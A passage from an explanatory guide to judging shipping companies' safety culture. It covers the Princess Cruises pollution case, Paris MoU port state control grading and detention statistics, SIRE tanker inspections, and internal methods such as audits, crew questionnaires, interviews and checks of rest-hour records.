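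A fault on one ship is evidence about the company when it also occurs on other ships or results from a decision made ashore. Princess meets the first condition. Investigators found that engineers on the *Caribbean Princess* and four sister ships broke the law in two further ways. They opened a salt water valve during treatment to keep the monitor from sounding an alarm and stopping the discharge, and they pumped oily water overboard through the graywater system. The company also admitted that managers ashore had failed to supervise the *Caribbean Princess* adequately. A Justice Department official blamed "more than just bad actors on one ship". He spoke for the prosecution, but the spread across five ships supports his claim even if headquarters never ordered any dumping. Under the test for repeated concealment, Princess was an avoidance company in 2013.

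The same reasoning applies to Princess's parent company, Carnival Corporation. The plea agreement placed ships from eight Carnival cruise line companies under court supervision for five years. That alone does not make Carnival an avoidance group, since a parent company can own one bad subsidiary. In 2019, however, Princess and Carnival admitted six violations of probation, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* (2019) attributes to senior Carnival management. Two of the six involved teams that visited ships before the court's inspections without telling the court. Preparing for inspections is ordinary practice in shipping, but one purpose of these visits was to avoid adverse findings, and after the judge ordered the practice to stop, a second undisclosed programme began.

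The problem then shifted from hiding faults to limiting what the group could learn about them. By October 2021 the court's monitor and the outside auditor saw "a culture that seeks to minimize or avoid information that is negative". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation* (2022), Princess admitted that internal investigators had not been free to set the scope of their investigations, and that management had influenced and delayed drafts. However, the company had found some of the earlier violations itself, and Princess had upgraded the pollution equipment on every ship in its fleet. By the tests above, Carnival's conduct up to 2019 still counts as avoidance at group level, because its managers were involved in concealment.

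The verdict applies only to pollution and the period the evidence covers. It does not show that Carnival's crews neglected fire drills. To judge fire safety, an assessor has to answer the three questions again with evidence about fires.

### Motive and conduct

All three questions are about a company's conduct. They can't establish whether it looks for hazards out of concern for its crews or out of fear of lawsuits, but choosing a type doesn't require knowing its motive.

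Even a long investigation may not settle the motive. The admitted facts in the Princess case refer only to a "perceived motive", which was money. The chief engineer had told his subordinates that unloading the waste properly in port cost too much and that his superintendent ashore wouldn't want to pay for it. That is evidence of what the engineers believed about the superintendent, but not of what he would have said if asked.

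Public statements are even weaker evidence. When Princess agreed to plead guilty, its president, Jan Swartz, apologised and described new training, procedures and equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Princess Cruises to pay $40-million fine for dumping oily waste* (2016). Travel Weekly reported that after the 2019 plea, Carnival said it remained committed to environmental excellence. Both statements may have been sincere, but a company that regretted only being caught would have issued the same ones.

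Inspections have a similar weakness, because a company can behave well to appear committed. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models this mathematically with two kinds of firm. A committed firm complies in every period, whatever the enforcement, while a strategic firm chooses each time whether to comply. The inspector can't see which kind it is dealing with, and a strategic firm can influence the inspector's guess through its behaviour.

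A simple calculation shows how little the inspector may learn. Suppose that half of all firms are committed, and that a strategic firm passes each inspection with a probability of 0.9. After ten clean inspections, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the firm is committed as

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 0.74.$$

If the strategic firm always complies when an inspector is present, the probability stays at 0.5 after any number of inspections. The first question therefore concerns breaches that nobody is likely to see. Whistleblowers, court cases and surprise inspections sometimes reveal such breaches.

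Motive still helps predict what a company will do when its circumstances change. An assessor who has good evidence of motive should record it as a forecast without changing the company's type.

A tanker company may spend more on maintenance than the law requires because its customers insist on it. Tanker owners need the approval of the big oil companies to get work, as a post on the blog Codie points out. Since customers' conditions count as rules, this company belongs to the minimal compliance type, though its rules are stricter than its competitors'. The assessor can test this by looking at a hazard that the customers don't check, or at a ship that the company charters to somebody less demanding. If the extra care disappears there, the label is right. The company's tankers may still be safer than those of an owner who has less money but sincerely looks for hazards. However, its standards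 can be expected to fall if the demanding customers leave.

People can also breach a procedure with good motives. Suppose a company's written procedure requires sailors to ride in the lifeboat whenever they practise lowering it. A chief mate finds corrosion on the hook that holds the boat and lowers it empty. Storkersen, writing about Norwegian coastal transport, notes that the ISM Code has improved safety thinking but also produced problematic procedures, and that more commitment from managers or more involvement of seafarers could improve them.

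If the mate logs what he did and tells the office, he has concealed nothing and has acted on a hazard. The company's type then depends on how the office responds. *Creating a culture of safety* offers the somewhat awkward advice that people should be held accountable if they knowingly violate procedures but dismissed only if they intended harm. A company with a genuine safety culture would replace the hook, check the other ships and rewrite the procedure.

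The mate may instead log a normal drill because the office punishes any departure from the manual. His false entry doesn't count towards the avoidance test, although it looks like avoidance, because departing from the manual made the drill safer. It does count against the company on reporting, and a company whose crews have to hide sensible decisions can't have a genuine safety culture.

### Cases that fit none of the types

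BC Ferries, a Canadian operator, seems to be an example of the willing but incompetent company. It adopted the ISM Code voluntarily after accidents in 1992 and 1995. Evacuation plans for its ships became a legal requirement in 1996, but the company was still developing them when the *Queen of the North* ran aground and sank on 22 March 2006. Two passengers were never found and are presumed dead.

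Hanchrow quotes the Canadian investigation, which found that internal and external audits had missed several shortcomings. External auditors may also have been more lenient because the company had adopted the Code voluntarily. *Tactics for Internal Compliance* (2020), a literature review, lists poor routines and a lack of capacity or knowledge among the causes of unintended breaches, and these seem to explain this case better than evasion does. The government inspector singled out the missing plan only in early March 2006, so the company had less than three weeks to respond before the ship sank. An assessor should record "rules not met, no concealment found" instead of assigning a type.

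The owner of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* is a less sympathetic example. The official inquiry found that the directors didn't properly understand their duties and hadn't considered what orders they should give to keep their ships safe. By the inquiry's account, they failed to meet their obligations without ever choosing to evade them, so it would be misleading to call them avoiders.

A company under close supervision can also be impossible to classify. While a court's monitor and outside auditors are examining its ships, few breaches are likely to go unseen, so good conduct doesn't show whether the company would commit breaches that no one would notice. Bad conduct can still show this, as Carnival's undisclosed visits did. If a supervised company behaves well, the assessor can't rule out any of the types until the supervision ends and there is evidence of how the company behaves without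 it.

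## Reading the signals visible from outside

An assessor who can't visit a company's offices or speak to its crews has to judge its type from observable signals. Many of these are public, including inspection results, flags, classification societies, ships' ages and most serious accidents. Tanker customers also share inspection reports among themselves. Nearly every bad sign could have an innocent explanation, such as an old ship or a strict inspector.

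### Detentions and deficiencies

Members of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) inspected foreign ships 16,474 times in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of these inspections, or 60 per cent, so an ordinary deficiency is no evidence of avoidance. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.18 per cent of inspections.

A detention suggests that a company neglects its ships or can't manage them. It doesn't necessarily mean that the company evades rules, since an honest owner whose spare part went to the wrong port would also have a ship detained. LMITAC's *PSC detentions*, a summary of an industry report, reports a forecast that authorities will detain one in seven merchant ships at least once in the next three years, most of them for the first time. Repeated detentions across several ships are better evidence than a single detention.

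An owner's response to a detention is even better evidence. From 2023 to 2025, the Paris MoU banned ships from its ports 45 times: 33 times for multiple detentions, 11 times because a ship failed to call at the repair yard it had been sent to, and once because a ship left port despite being detained. In the 12 cases that didn't involve multiple detentions, somebody disregarded a direct order, and few public signals point more strongly to avoidance.

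The type of deficiency matters more than the number, because an invented record of rest hours suggests concealment, whereas a worn fire door suggests poor upkeep. Inspectors cite the ISM Code most often, with 2,322 deficiencies recorded against it in 2025. They don't audit the safety management system, but they can record an ISM deficiency when faults on board suggest that the system isn't working.

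Counts also depend on where a ship trades. Inspectors in China found an average of 4.13 deficiencies per inspection in 2025, but those in the Guangxi region found 7.09, according to China's *Annual Report on Port State Control Data Analysis* (2025). Bulk carriers averaged 3.92 in Australia in 2023, against 2.00 across the inspection regimes that IBJ compared. Either stricter inspectors or worse ships could explain such gaps. The Black Sea countries had a detention rate of 6.78 per cent in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, and LMITAC attributes their high rate to an influx of older ships. The categories vary too. DNV's *Port State Control*, an update from a large classification society, notes that only the US Coast Guard and the Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific, use one of the common ISM codes, for maintenance.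 Comparisons are therefore safest between companies whose ships call at the same ports.

### How the Paris MoU grades a company

The Paris MoU grades each company daily on its inspections over the previous 36 months. An annex to the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, as later amended, sets out the method, and *Commission Regulation (EU) No 802/2010* puts it into EU law. The averages in *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1146* were still based on this method.

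The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the deficiencies on all the company's ships, counting 5 points for each ISM deficiency and 1 point for any other. Divide the total by the number of inspections to get the *deficiency index*.
2. Divide the number of detentions by the number of inspections to get the *detention index*.
3. Compare both with the averages for the whole region. The deficiency index counts as average if it is within 2 points of the regional figure, and the detention index if it is within 2 percentage points.
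4. Look up the grade in the table below.

| | Deficiency index below average | Deficiency index average | Deficiency index above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detention index below average** | High | Medium | Low |
| **Detention index average** | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Detention index above average** | Low | Low | Very low |

The regional averages can be estimated from the annual report. From 2023 to 2025 there were 49,762 inspections, 2,001 detentions and about 149,260 deficiencies, of which 6,971 came under the ISM Code. That gives an average of 3.56 points per inspection and a detention rate of 4.02 per cent. The official averages differ slightly because they leave out inspections with no company number on record, as the Paris MoU's *Company Performance Calculator* explains. On these estimates, a company's deficiency index counts as average between 1.56 and 5.56 points, and its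 detention index between 2.02 and 6.02 per cent.

Suppose a company has had 20 inspections, with 60 deficiencies, 6 of them under the ISM Code, and 2 detentions. Its indices are

$$\text{deficiency index} = \frac{54 \times 1 + 6 \times 5}{20} = \frac{84}{20} = 4.2$$

$$\text{detention index} = \frac{2}{20} = 10\%.$$

The deficiency index is average and the detention index is above average, so the company's grade is *low*.

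With one detention instead of two, the company's detention rate would have been 5 per cent and its grade medium. The extra weight for ISM deficiencies did not change the grade, because without it the deficiency index would have been 3.0, which is also average. It would take 13 ISM deficiencies among the 60 to lower the grade to very low.

If any of a company's ships is banned, the company's detention index counts as above average for 36 months, so its grade can't be better than low during that time. A low or very low grade counts against each of the company's ships when the Paris MoU decides how often to inspect them. The EU's maritime safety agency publishes the names of companies whose grade has been low or very low for 36 consecutive months. The Tokyo MoU planned to start publishing official lists of high-performing and under-performing companies in 2026, according to its *Annual Report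 on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

The formula makes no allowance for the type of ship. General cargo ships had detention rates of 7.07, 6.99 and 6.78 per cent in the three years to 2025, so a large company that matched the rate for that trade would have an above-average detention rate and get a low grade. Container ships had a rate of 1.98 per cent in 2025, so a container line could have three times that rate and still count as average. Ignoring ship type makes sense for choosing which ships to inspect, because general cargo ships have more serious faults. To classify a company's commitment to safety, an assessor should compare it with others that run similar ships.

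### How little a small fleet reveals

The Paris MoU sets no minimum number of inspections for a company's grade, and a company with none at all gets a medium. But a handful of inspections can't distinguish a good company from a bad one. If a company's true detention rate is $p$ and inspections are independent, the chance of a clean record after $n$ inspections is $(1-p)^n$. For ten inspections,

$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.66 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.88^{10} \approx 0.28.$$

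A company with a true rate of 4 per cent, close to the regional average, has a clean record about 66 per cent of the time, while a company with three times that rate has one about 28 per cent of the time.

The remaining 34 per cent of the ordinary companies have at least one detention. One detention in ten inspections is a rate of 10 per cent, so they all get a low or very low grade through bad luck. If one company in ten has the 12 per cent rate and the others have the 4 per cent rate, about four out of five companies with a detention will be ordinary.

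Accuracy improves slowly with more inspections. After 50 inspections, an assessor who draws the line between three and four detentions would place each of the two companies correctly about 86 per cent of the time. Few companies have that many inspections. In *Top 10 PSC Performers L36M* (2026), RISK4SEA, a firm that sells inspection data, counted 986 managers in one segment of the world fleet. Of these, 491 had fewer than ten inspections in that segment over 36 months, and only 53 had at least 50.

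Deficiencies accumulate faster than detentions, at about three per inspection in the Paris region, so they are more informative about a small company. But they also depend more on the individual inspector. For a company with two or three ships, reading every inspection report is better than calculating a rate.

### Flags and classification societies

The Paris MoU does allow for chance when it grades flags. It takes 7 per cent as the acceptable detention rate and puts a flag on its black list only if the number of detentions over three years is significantly higher than that rate would produce. For $N$ inspections, the limit is

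$$u = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645\sqrt{N \times 0.07 \times 0.93}.$$

A similar formula, with the last two terms subtracted, gives the limit for the white list, and flags between the limits are grey. The Paris MoU (2026) applies the test only to flags with 30 or more inspections. If the test also covered the company in the example above, the black limit for its 20 inspections would be 3.8 detentions. The company had two detentions, so it would be grey, although its official grade is low.

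A black-listed flag suggests that an owner was looking for lenient control. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors detained Norwegian-flagged ships in 1.3 per cent of inspections and Cameroonian-flagged ones in 32 per cent. But black-listed flags accounted for only about a fifth of all detentions in the region, so an assessor who looked only at those flags would miss most of the ships with serious faults. The white list is also broad. It includes Panama, whose detention rate of 5.9 per cent is above the regional average but below the 7 per cent yardstick.

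An owner may have an innocent reason for the choice of flag, such as tax. A false flag is much stronger evidence of avoidance, because the ship claims a registration it doesn't have. Maritime Professional's *Paris tackles fraudulent certificates* reports that the number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates is growing, and that the Paris MoU is preparing guidance for its inspectors. The assessor still has to find out whether the owner knew the registration was false, since a fraudulent registry may have deceived the owner.

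The choice of classification society is a similar signal. Over the three years, inspectors held DNV responsible for serious faults in 26 detentions out of 18,350 inspections. For the societies that the annual report groups as "other", the figure was 35 detentions out of 342 inspections. An owner who uses a society with a poor record may want easy surveys, or may be choosing on price or the location of the nearest surveyor. These figures cover only detentions in which the inspector blamed the society, so they measure the quality of its surveys, not its customers' honesty. From July 2027, according to the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a serious fault will count against whichever society issued or endorsed the relevant certificate, and inspectors will no longer decide whether the society was responsible.

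If a classification society suspends or withdraws a ship's class for safety reasons, that is stronger evidence about the owner's commitment to safety than the owner's original choice of society. Port states in the Paris MoU region must then inspect the ship at its next call.

### Age, changes of name or flag, and casualties

Old ships have more faults and cost more to maintain, so an old fleet may belong to an owner who spends as little as possible. It may also belong to a careful owner who can't afford new ships, or who works in a trade with low freight rates. The Paris MoU adds a point to a ship's risk score once it is more than 12 years old, whatever its condition.

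Newer ships don't always have fewer deficiencies. Among bulk carriers under 35,000 tons in the Paris region, RISK4SEA's *PSC Primary KPIs* (2026) gives 2.79 deficiencies per inspection for ships up to five years old, 1.18 for those aged 6 to 10, and 4.16 for those aged 11 to 15. The high figure for the newest ships may reflect a small sample or crews still learning the equipment. An old ship with few faults is better evidence of good maintenance than a new one with the same record.

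A change of name or flag can hide a bad history, especially if it follows a detention, but most changes have ordinary causes, such as a sale, a new charterer or a refinancing. A change of company matters more to the Paris MoU's grade. If an owner with a very low grade sets up a new management company and transfers his ships to it, the new company has no inspection record, so it starts with a medium grade. Each ship keeps its inspection history and IMO number, so the assessor can trace the ships and check whether the same people still run them.

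Casualties (accidents to ships) are the outcome that matters most, but they are rare. If each ship had a 1 per cent chance of a serious casualty per year, a five-ship company would have about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years. At twice the risk, it would still have a 36 per cent chance. Another ship may also have caused the casualty, and companies that sail in ice or crowded straits face more danger. The assessor should therefore look at the cause given in the investigation report, and at whether the company had already seen the same fault elsewhere. Minor accidents are a doubtful signal, because a company that reports them honestly will appear to have more.

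### Customers' inspections of tankers

Oil companies inspect tankers before they hire them. Their association, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), runs the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE), in which an accredited inspector examines a tanker and other potential customers can read the report. The inspection isn't compulsory and has no pass or fail result, as Grbić, Čulin and Perković (2018) explain in *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers*, but it is hard to trade without one. Montenegro and Nylund write in *Navigating the Human Factor* that the industry sees SIRE as a "ticket to trade".

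SIRE's requirements are often stricter than the law. In a presentation to the California State Lands Commission (2014), an inspector gave the example of electrical insulation. Classification societies typically accepted a resistance of 1 to 2 megohms, while SIRE required at least 5, so he sometimes recorded an observation about equipment that was legal. A company can therefore have a long list of observations without breaking the law. If the list is short, that shows only that the company meets its customers' conditions, which count as rules.

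OCIMF replaced the programme with SIRE 2.0 on 2 September 2024. West P&I, a ship insurer, says in its notice *OCIMF has declared September 2nd as the go live date* that an algorithm now selects a separate set of questions for each inspection, based partly on the tanker's type and past performance. A guide from OCIMF shows that the reports also separate observations about equipment, procedures and people. This separation could help an assessor a good deal, because an inspector who tests only whether an emergency pump starts would miss that the engineer can't explain when to use it.

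The company still knows that the inspector is coming. Under OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Conditions of Participation, Policies and, Procedures* (2023), inspections are booked, a company superintendent may attend as an observer, and the company can comment on the draft report and challenge it. These are fair protections against a mistaken inspector, but they mean that a good report shows how the ship performs when everybody has prepared. Reports also go out of date, and customers can download them for only 12 months, according to OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0*. The number of reports doesn't indicate quality, because OCIMF lets each oil company decide how often to inspect.

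A second OCIMF programme, Tanker Management and Self Assessment (TMSA), covers the company ashore. The operator grades its own management on subjects such as maintenance, navigation and incident investigation. Each subject has four levels, and the higher ones describe practices that go well beyond the law. High grades could in principle indicate a genuine safety culture, but the company awards them itself and customers use them to choose ships. The most useful check is to compare the grades with SIRE inspection results. If an operator gives itself the top level for maintenance but SIRE inspectors keep finding badly maintained equipment on its ships, it either doesn't know the state of its fleet or isn't telling its customers about it.

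Signals from customers and port states can overlap. RightShip's *Safety Score 1 and 2*, a rating that customers use to vet ships, includes a rule for any ship with three port state detentions in 24 months. An assessor who counts both the detentions and the poor rating counts the same evidence twice.

### Which signals go with later accidents

Simply comparing ships' inspection records with their accidents can mislead, because old ships may have both more deficiencies and more accidents. In *Predictive power of inspection outcomes for future shipping accidents* (2018), Christiaan Heij and Sabine Knapp, econometricians at Erasmus University Rotterdam, therefore asked whether deficiencies help to predict accidents once a ship's type, age, size, flag and owner are known. They used worldwide data and sorted the deficiencies into eight groups related to human factors, such as the crew's qualifications.

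Detentions alone are a poor guide to accidents, because a ship's probability of detention is only very weakly correlated with its probability of a serious accident. *Targeting with combined risk dimensions* (2018) compared five ways of choosing ships to inspect. One used detention risk alone, one used accident risk alone, and three combined the two by taking the higher, the lower or the average. The researchers estimated each ship's risk from data up to December 2017, then checked which ships had detentions or serious accidents from January to March 2018. All four methods that used accident risk did better than the one that used only detention risk. Three months is a short test for such rare events, but it was fair because the researchers had fixed their scores before the accidents happened.

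Authorities still choose which ships to inspect mainly from past inspection results, according to Knapp and Heij's *Improved Strategies for the Maritime Industry to Target Vessels for Inspection* (2020). The Tokyo MoU argues that its inspections work, citing a fall in its region's casualty rate and that rate's strong correlation with the detention rate (World Ports, *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). But two regional rates can fall together for many reasons, and the correlation doesn't show that the companies with the most detentions have the most accidents.

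Targeting also biases the data behind all these comparisons. The Paris MoU inspects high-risk ships every 5 to 6 months, standard ones every 10 to 12 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. Suppose half the ships in a region are high-risk, inspected every 6 months and detained in 12 per cent of inspections, and the other half are low-risk, inspected every 36 months and detained in 2 per cent. The average rate across ships is 7 per cent, but the high-risk ships are inspected six times as often, so the published rate would be 10.6 per cent.

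Targeting also affects each company's record. Inspectors always give high-risk ships the most thorough type of inspection in their regular checks, but on many other ships they start by checking the certificates and looking around. A ship can therefore collect more deficiencies once it is labelled high-risk, even if its condition hasn't changed, which helps to keep its company's grade low. A low-risk ship may go three years without an inspection, so its good record can be badly out of date.

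Inspections also change the ships. If an inspector finds a dangerous fault and the owner repairs it, the accident it might have caused doesn't happen. The data then contain a poor inspection result followed by no accident, which makes deficiencies look like a worse predictor of accidents than they would be without repairs.

Some ships hardly appear in the data. The Paris MoU warns of ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and so escape its regular inspections. Many of the most determined avoiders may operate such ships.

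### Why the upper two types look alike

Nearly all these signals measure breaches of rules. Even a company that hides most of its breaches may leave traces such as a ban, a false certificate or a string of detentions. Companies that comply minimally and those with a genuine safety culture both follow the rules, so the best record either can have is one with no breaches.

In an instruction to inspectors, the Paris MoU tells them that they are taking a sample, that they see the ship on one particular day, and that they may not understand the language of the safety management documents. Such an inspection would not reveal the cold starts on the five sister ships.

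Detention rates are even less useful for distinguishing minimal compliance from a genuine safety culture. Suppose a minimal compliance company has a true detention rate of 2 per cent and a company with a genuine safety culture has a rate of 1 per cent. After ten inspections, the first has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record and the second a 90 per cent chance, so a clean record hardly helps to tell them apart. Even after 50 inspections, the chances are 36 and 61 per cent.

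A good company can also look worse than it is. If a chief engineer shows the inspector a fault the inspector would have missed, the deficiency goes on the company's record and may raise its index. A skilled avoider can look better than it is by hiding what it does wrong, as the engineers on the *Caribbean Princess* did for years.

An assessor can sometimes identify an avoidance company with fair confidence from outside evidence alone. For a company with a long and clean record, the assessor can usually conclude only "minimal compliance or genuine safety culture", with a note that careful concealment remains possible. SIRE 2.0's observations about people and procedures may narrow this down for tankers, because an inspector who talks to the crew can find out whether they understand the reasons for a procedure. In other trades, the assessor needs evidence from inside the company.

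## Reading the signals found inside

An assessor with access to a company can read its documents, give its staff a questionnaire, interview them and watch them work, and it makes sense to do these in that order. Documents take little effort to read and establish what the company claims to do. A questionnaire can reach every ship, and the answers show which ships or ranks need a closer look. Interviews bring out the reasons behind the answers. Observation takes the most time, so it should come last, when the assessor knows what to look for. Rereading the documents afterwards is worthwhile, because somebody who has watched the work will notice odd entries that looked normal the first time.

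Another reason to give the questionnaire before the interviews is that crews talk to each other about an interviewer's questions, which would make their written answers more alike. The assessor should also choose which ships to visit, because the company would offer its best ones.

### Documents and audits

An audit is meant to compare what a company does with what the ISM Code and the company's own safety management system require. In practice, auditors often compare one document with another instead. *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* quotes a company auditor as saying, "Checking documentation is in fact the only thing I do."

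Records are more informative when they can be compared with others that different people made for different purposes. A rest sheet may show the second officer asleep at 01:30, while the mooring log lists her as in charge of the stern lines at that time. The maintenance system may list a new pump seal that nobody ordered. Electronic records also store the time of each entry, which can expose a company that catches up on its paperwork just before an audit. One seafarer described an office whose reviews of months of safety meetings were minutes apart.

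That account comes from the study of the ISM Code that IMO commissioned, which went to its safety committee in September 2024 as document MSC 109/INF.3. A panel of four experts combined several kinds of evidence:

- interviews with 30 representatives of flag states, shipping companies, port inspectors, seafarers and others, out of 51 invited;
- an online survey of 1,501 working seafarers;
- 65 accident investigation reports;
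- audit results for 2019 to 2023 from six classification societies and one flag state;
- ISM deficiencies and detentions recorded in the Tokyo MoU region from 2013 to 2023.

One society's auditors found non-conformities (failures to meet a requirement of the Code) in about 9 per cent of their audits, while another's found them in 45 to 50 per cent. Either the two societies have very different customers or their auditors apply different standards, so an assessor should compare companies by their number of non-conformities only if the same society audited them.

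Auditors also find some problems more easily than others. Maintenance accounted for 31.6 per cent of the non-conformities that the societies found in ship audits, and the captain's authority for only 2.3 per cent. Yet seafarers told the panel that commercial pressure could override the captain, and that captains who used their authority needed better protection. The panel thinks audits and inspections probably have difficulty detecting these problems.

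Safety management contributed to 53 of the 65 accidents. In 50 cases, the panel's analysts thought an inspection could have revealed the weakness beforehand, though they were less certain about 13 of these. The panel had searched for reports that mentioned safety management, so 53 out of 65 is not the share for accidents in general. The analysts also knew how each accident had happened, so they may have overestimated what an inspector would have noticed.

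The interviewees complained of rushed audits, remote audits and auditors who didn't ask to see a drill. Nearly all the groups saw a risk of a conflict of interest, because the owner pays the classification society that audits the company.

Better auditors might not solve the problem. Størkersen (2018) argues in *Bureaucracy overload calling for audit implosion* that the need to pass audits itself produces paperwork. She and her colleagues interviewed 83 people in the Norwegian maritime industry, including regulators, managers and seafarers, and did fieldwork on coastal shipping. Regulators there check that a safety management system exists and that the crew uses it, but they don't control its content. Managers therefore buy standard systems that are easy to audit, even though these are too complicated for small coastal vessels. The officers who navigate the ship have to turn these systems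 into practical routines for everyone else.

The rest of the crew benefit from those routines, but the navigators have more paperwork and less attention for navigation. Størkersen suggests that this may help explain why injuries on Norwegian coastal vessels have fallen since 1998 while ship accidents have increased. Interviews can't rule out other causes, such as changes in traffic. Still, a thick manual is poor evidence of commitment to safety, since the company may have bought it to satisfy the auditor, and asking the captain which pages he used last week is more useful.

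### Questionnaires

A questionnaire measures safety climate. Staff usually rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements should describe bad practice, so that a person who agrees with everything doesn't get a high score. The assessor reverses the answer to each of these statements by subtracting it from 6.

The types of organisation differ in how they handle breaches that nobody is likely to see, hazards that no rule covers, and reports that managers would rather not hear. The six invented examples below cover all three.

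| Statement | One seafarer's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| My recorded hours of rest are the hours I really rested | 2 | 2 |
| We sometimes tick off checks that we haven't done | 4 | 2 (reversed) |
| The office deals with hazards even when no rule requires it | 3 | 3 |
| We repair known faults mainly when an inspection is due | 4 | 2 (reversed) |
| I can stop an unsafe job without getting into trouble | 4 | 4 |
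| Reporting my own mistake could cost me my next contract | 5 | 1 (reversed) |

The seafarer's score is the average number of points:

$$\frac{2+2+3+2+4+1}{6} = \frac{14}{6} \approx 2.3.$$

A ship's score is the average of everyone's answers. No natural cutoff score separates minimal compliance from a genuine safety culture. The individual answers are more useful. For example, if a seafarer feels free to stop a dangerous job but expects to lose work for admitting a mistake, the interviewer should ask what happens after a report.

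Officers and ratings (crew members who aren't officers) need separate scores. If six officers average 4.2 and twelve ratings average 2.7, the ship's score is 3.2, which describes neither group. But the assessor can't divide a small crew much further without revealing who said what. On a ship with 20 people, rank, age and nationality together may identify one person, so the answers should go straight to the assessor, not through the captain.

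A large survey can still give an unreliable result. In 2004 and 2005, an expert group working for IMO collected 3,109 questionnaires from flag states, managers, seafarers and others, and 96 to 99 per cent of respondents considered the ISM Code useful. According to *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, the experts rejected this result because they believed the sample was biased towards supporters, and they recommended sending researchers into the field instead. In an earlier survey by Anderson, with over 3,000 questionnaires, seafarers from countries such as Britain were more dismissive of the Code than those from India or the Philippines. Two companies with equally safe ships could therefore get different scores because they recruit in different countries.

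The people with most to fear may not answer a survey. In the new IMO study, 273 seafarers, almost all of them officers, answered an open question about what to improve in the Code. Of these, 125 criticised the safety management system or its implementation on board, and many complained of too much paperwork. Only 13 mentioned a culture of blame, but this doesn't show that blame is rare, because the question wasn't about blame and few ratings took part.

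### Interviews and observation

Bhattacharya (2009), in *The Impact of the ISM Code on the Management of Occupational Health*, used interviews, observation and documents to study two shipping companies that ran tankers from offices in Europe. Both had valid certificates, carried cargo for major oil companies and had far fewer detentions than the industry average. An assessor looking only from outside could have classified them as showing either minimal compliance or a genuine safety culture.

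Between 2006 and 2009, the researcher interviewed 20 managers, then spent 49 days at sea on four ships and interviewed 67 seafarers for an average of 90 minutes each. The managers thought their safety management systems were sound and blamed accidents on seafarers who didn't follow them. The seafarers said experience kept them safe and the manuals were no help when something went wrong. Engineers on one ship had their own manual, with diagrams of the pipes and notes on hazards that earlier crews had met. It was older than the current managers' contract for the ship. These engineers were looking for hazards and recording them, but outside the company's official system.

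Observation on all four voyages showed that officers spent several hours a week on forms and checklists. They sometimes completed these afterwards or invented the entries, which the paperwork concealed. One second officer filled in the planning forms for a passage while on watch during the next one.

Both companies had a written policy of not blaming people who reported incidents. But their report forms included a question about whether the crew had ignored regulations, and listed possible causes such as lack of ability. A chief officer said his crew reported only injuries and damage, because the office would use anything else against them.

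The ratings' silence at safety meetings shows the need to interview people as well as observe them. Managers who noticed the silence blamed it on poor English, poor training or a lack of motivation. The ratings told Bhattacharya that they kept quiet deliberately. They worked on short contracts, and a bad remark in an appraisal could prevent them from getting another. He concluded that seafarers did not take part in safety management because they feared for their jobs and distrusted the managers.

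These companies didn't have a genuine safety culture, since their crews were afraid to report unwelcome facts. Minimal compliance fits them best if the crews did the required checks and falsified only the time on the form. If crews on several ships skipped checks that protected them and recorded the checks as done, the companies belong to the avoidance type. We can't tell from two tanker companies how common such fear is in shipping. However, both had good reputations and let a researcher aboard for weeks, and companies with more to hide would presumably have refused.

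An assessor should interview ratings without their officers present and ask managers the same questions as the crew. Questions about events, such as "When did you last stop a job, and what happened afterwards?", are better than questions about opinions, such as "Is safety important here?", because the assessor can check the answers. The written findings must also preserve confidentiality, since a description like "a chief officer on the company's only gas carrier" can identify the person.

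Few assessors can spend 49 days at sea, and crews behave more carefully while a stranger is watching. One voyage between two ports is still better than a morning in port, because the crew can't keep up this extra care through several night watches. If a voyage is impossible, the assessor can pick an emergency drill without notice and see whether the crew can do what the drill records describe.

### Adjusted records of work and rest

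Rest hours are a good test of internal methods, because the rule is precise and crews keep the records themselves. Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues investigated these records for the World Maritime University in *A Culture of Adjustment*. They held 71 interviews with 81 people, including seafarers, port inspectors and shipping company representatives, and two group discussions with inspectors. They found that seafarers commonly underreported their working hours or altered the records to show compliance.

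Seventeen of the 20 seafarers interviewed blamed understaffing. The problem was worst during busy port calls and on ships where people work six hours on and six hours off. Some participants also blamed the recording software, which encourages crews to adjust their entries until the entries comply. Others mentioned bonuses, performance targets and fear of the managers ashore. Participants believed crews could adjust any record, including those of maintenance, drills and oily waste.

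Port inspectors told Baumler and colleagues that they rarely check whether rest records are accurate. This may explain a gap reported by Bhatia and colleagues in 2024, which the IMO study cites. An inspection campaign found that at least 90 per cent of ships complied with the rules on work and rest, while a survey of 4,860 seafarers found compliance rates between 11.7 and 16.1 per cent. Tired and angry seafarers may have been more likely to answer the survey, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The evidence is not fully independent, because Baumler worked on both studies and the leader of the IMO panel co-wrote the comparison.

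If adjusted records are this common, the test for repeated concealment would place much of the industry in the avoidance type. That is acceptable as long as the classification applies only to rest hours.

An assessor can tell companies apart better by how the office responds to an honest record of a breach than by whether false records exist. One seafarer in the IMO survey said that when the software showed a breach in red, his company told the crew they had organised the work badly. Another company might send an extra officer or delay the departure. The assessor can look for recorded breaches and trace what the office did about them. A fleet that has recorded no breaches in a year of short port calls either has unusually large crews or is falsifying its records.

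### More near-miss reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a heavy shackle that falls and lands beside a sailor. The number of reports depends on both danger and honesty:

$$\text{reports} = \text{near misses} \times \text{share that people report}.$$

If near-miss reports rise from 40 to 80 in a year, near misses may have doubled, or people may have started to report twice the share of them. The assessor should first check whether the fleet has grown, then estimate what share of near misses people report.

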